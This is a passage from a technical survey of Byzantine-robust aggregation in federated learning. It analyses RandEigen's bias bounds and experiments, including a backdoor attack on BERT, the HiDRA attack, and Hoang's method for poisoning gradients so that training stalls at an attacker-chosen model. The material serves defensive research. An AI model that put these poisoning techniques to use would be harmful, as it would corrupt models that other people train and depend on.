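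1. estimates the top eigenvalue and eigenvector of the shortened vectors by power iteration;
2. stops if the eigenvalue differs from the previous round's by no more than one part in 100,000;
3. removes each vector with a probability equal to its distance from the mean along that eigenvector, divided by the largest such distance.

The server always removes the farthest vector. It also stops after 2nε rounds, or once no more than (1 − 5ε)n vectors are left. It then returns the average of the remaining vectors at their original lengths. The total computation is proportional to nd·log d.

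Lee and colleagues call RandEigen the first rule with a dimension-free bound and a running time nearly linear in nd, but this overlooks the 2019 estimators. It may still be the first that is simple enough to run on neural networks. The random projection takes about 1,400·nd multiplications, while the exact method's inner products take n·nd, so the projection saves arithmetic only when there are more than about 1,400 vectors.

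The theory covers ε below 1/12. The expected bias is then at most

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · √λ.

This bound does not depend on d, but it grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 1/12 it is 116√λ, and at ε = 0.01 it is 903√λ, although one bad vector in a hundred can hardly do more harm than eight in a hundred. SMEA's bound at ε = 1/12 is 0.63√λ. The proof therefore shows that the bias does not grow with the number of parameters, but it does not closely limit how large the bias is.

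The experiments go beyond the theory. They use ε = 0.2, with 100 clients for images and 20 for fine-tuning BERT, a language model, to classify sentiment. At this ε, the limit of (1 − 5ε)n vectors is zero, so it no longer stops the server from discarding honest clients. The table gives the accuracies.

| Task | Plain mean, no attack | RandEigen, no attack | Chunked filtering, HiDRA | RandEigen, HiDRA |
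|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5% | 94.5% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 81.1% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment (BERT) | 94.5% | 92.5% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. It also withstood the other attacks tested, including a backdoor attack on BERT that succeeded every time against the plain mean and 6.6% of the time against RandEigen. It kept working up to about ε = 0.33.

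RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per aggregation on the image tasks, compared with about 37 for chunked filtering. It was about 15 times as fast as ordinary filtering with the full d × d covariance matrix on vectors of 1,000 coordinates, and more than 300 times as fast at about 9,000. Filtering with the n × n matrix would have been a stronger baseline.

Lee and colleagues credit RandEigen's result against HiDRA to both the absence of chunks and the convergence check. The result is less conclusive than it looks, because HiDRA was tuned to a fixed threshold on separate chunks, and RandEigen uses neither. An attack aimed at the convergence check would be a better test.

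*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) tested RandEigen with 30 clients fine-tuning language models. Some clients trained on text with a hidden statistical watermark so that they could later prove that their data had contributed, and the server used RandEigen to remove their updates. With two to nine watermarking clients, it removed at least 90% of their updates, and the model's loss rose by at most 0.34%. But about half of the updates it removed came from ordinary clients. When every client trained on machine-generated text and the watermark was set to zero strength, 93% of the removed updates came from ordinary clients. The watermarking clients were honest participants with unusual data, so RandEigen, despite its dimension-free bound, excluded an honest minority as median-based rules do.

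### Small biases and smaller models

Lee and colleagues caution that an attack may stay within the bound on the bias in each step and still reach its goal over many steps. This applies to every rule in this section. Even a persistent bias of 0.5√λ can move the final parameters a long way when the loss is nearly flat, as in the one-parameter example of the first section.

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, gives an extreme case for the geometric median and per-example clipping. In linear and logistic regression, an example's gradient points along its input. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, the gradients of honest examples are nearly perpendicular to one another and largely cancel. Hoang proves that their average, after each has been shortened to length 1, has length at most 12/√d. For h honest and f bad examples, the honest pull is therefore at most about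 12h/√d, and the attackers can cancel it once

d ≥ 169 · (h/f)².

The attacker can then make any model they like a point where training stops. This is easy to do against the geometric median. The attacker draws ordinary-looking inputs and labels them with the desired model's predictions, so that these examples have zero gradient at that model. The geometric median is zero too, because the combined pull of the honest gradients is not strong enough to move it away.

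With 1% of the examples bad, the condition holds for d = 1.7 million parameters. The theorem also requires at least 6,272·d·ln d honest examples, or about 150 billion, although the constant 6,272 is probably loose. In experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Hoang found that using fewer input features reduced the model's capacity but also gave the attacker fewer directions to use.

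Hoang suggests that perhaps no reasonable aggregation rule can help once f√d is much larger than h. That seems too pessimistic for linear regression with far more examples than parameters. Suppose the inputs are standard normal, the labels have no noise, and the parameters are at distance r from their true values. The average honest gradient has length r, and λ = 2r². With 1% of the examples bad, HiDRA can shift the mean by about 0.4r despite a filter with a threshold of 9λ. The step still points towards the true parameters, so the attacker cannot hold training at a wrong model. With fewer examples than parameters, λ grows and this argument weakens.

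*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the dimension, but only to save time. It uses a random projection to reduce each client's vector to fewer coordinates, runs a distance-based rule such as Krum or the geometric median on the projected vectors, and applies the resulting weights to the original ones. The number of coordinates needed depends on the number of clients, not on the size of the model. For 100 clients, about 8,000 coordinates per vector keep squared lengths accurate to within 50% with 99% probability, but the proven error bound triples. Accuracy within 10% raises the bound by only 22%, but takes about 200,000 coordinates.

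The projection method does not work for the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, because it mixes all coordinates together. It speeds up distance-based rules considerably in experiments, but it does not remove their √d bias, because it preserves the distances between vectors. A well-placed bad vector therefore stays close to the honest ones, and Krum still tends to select it.
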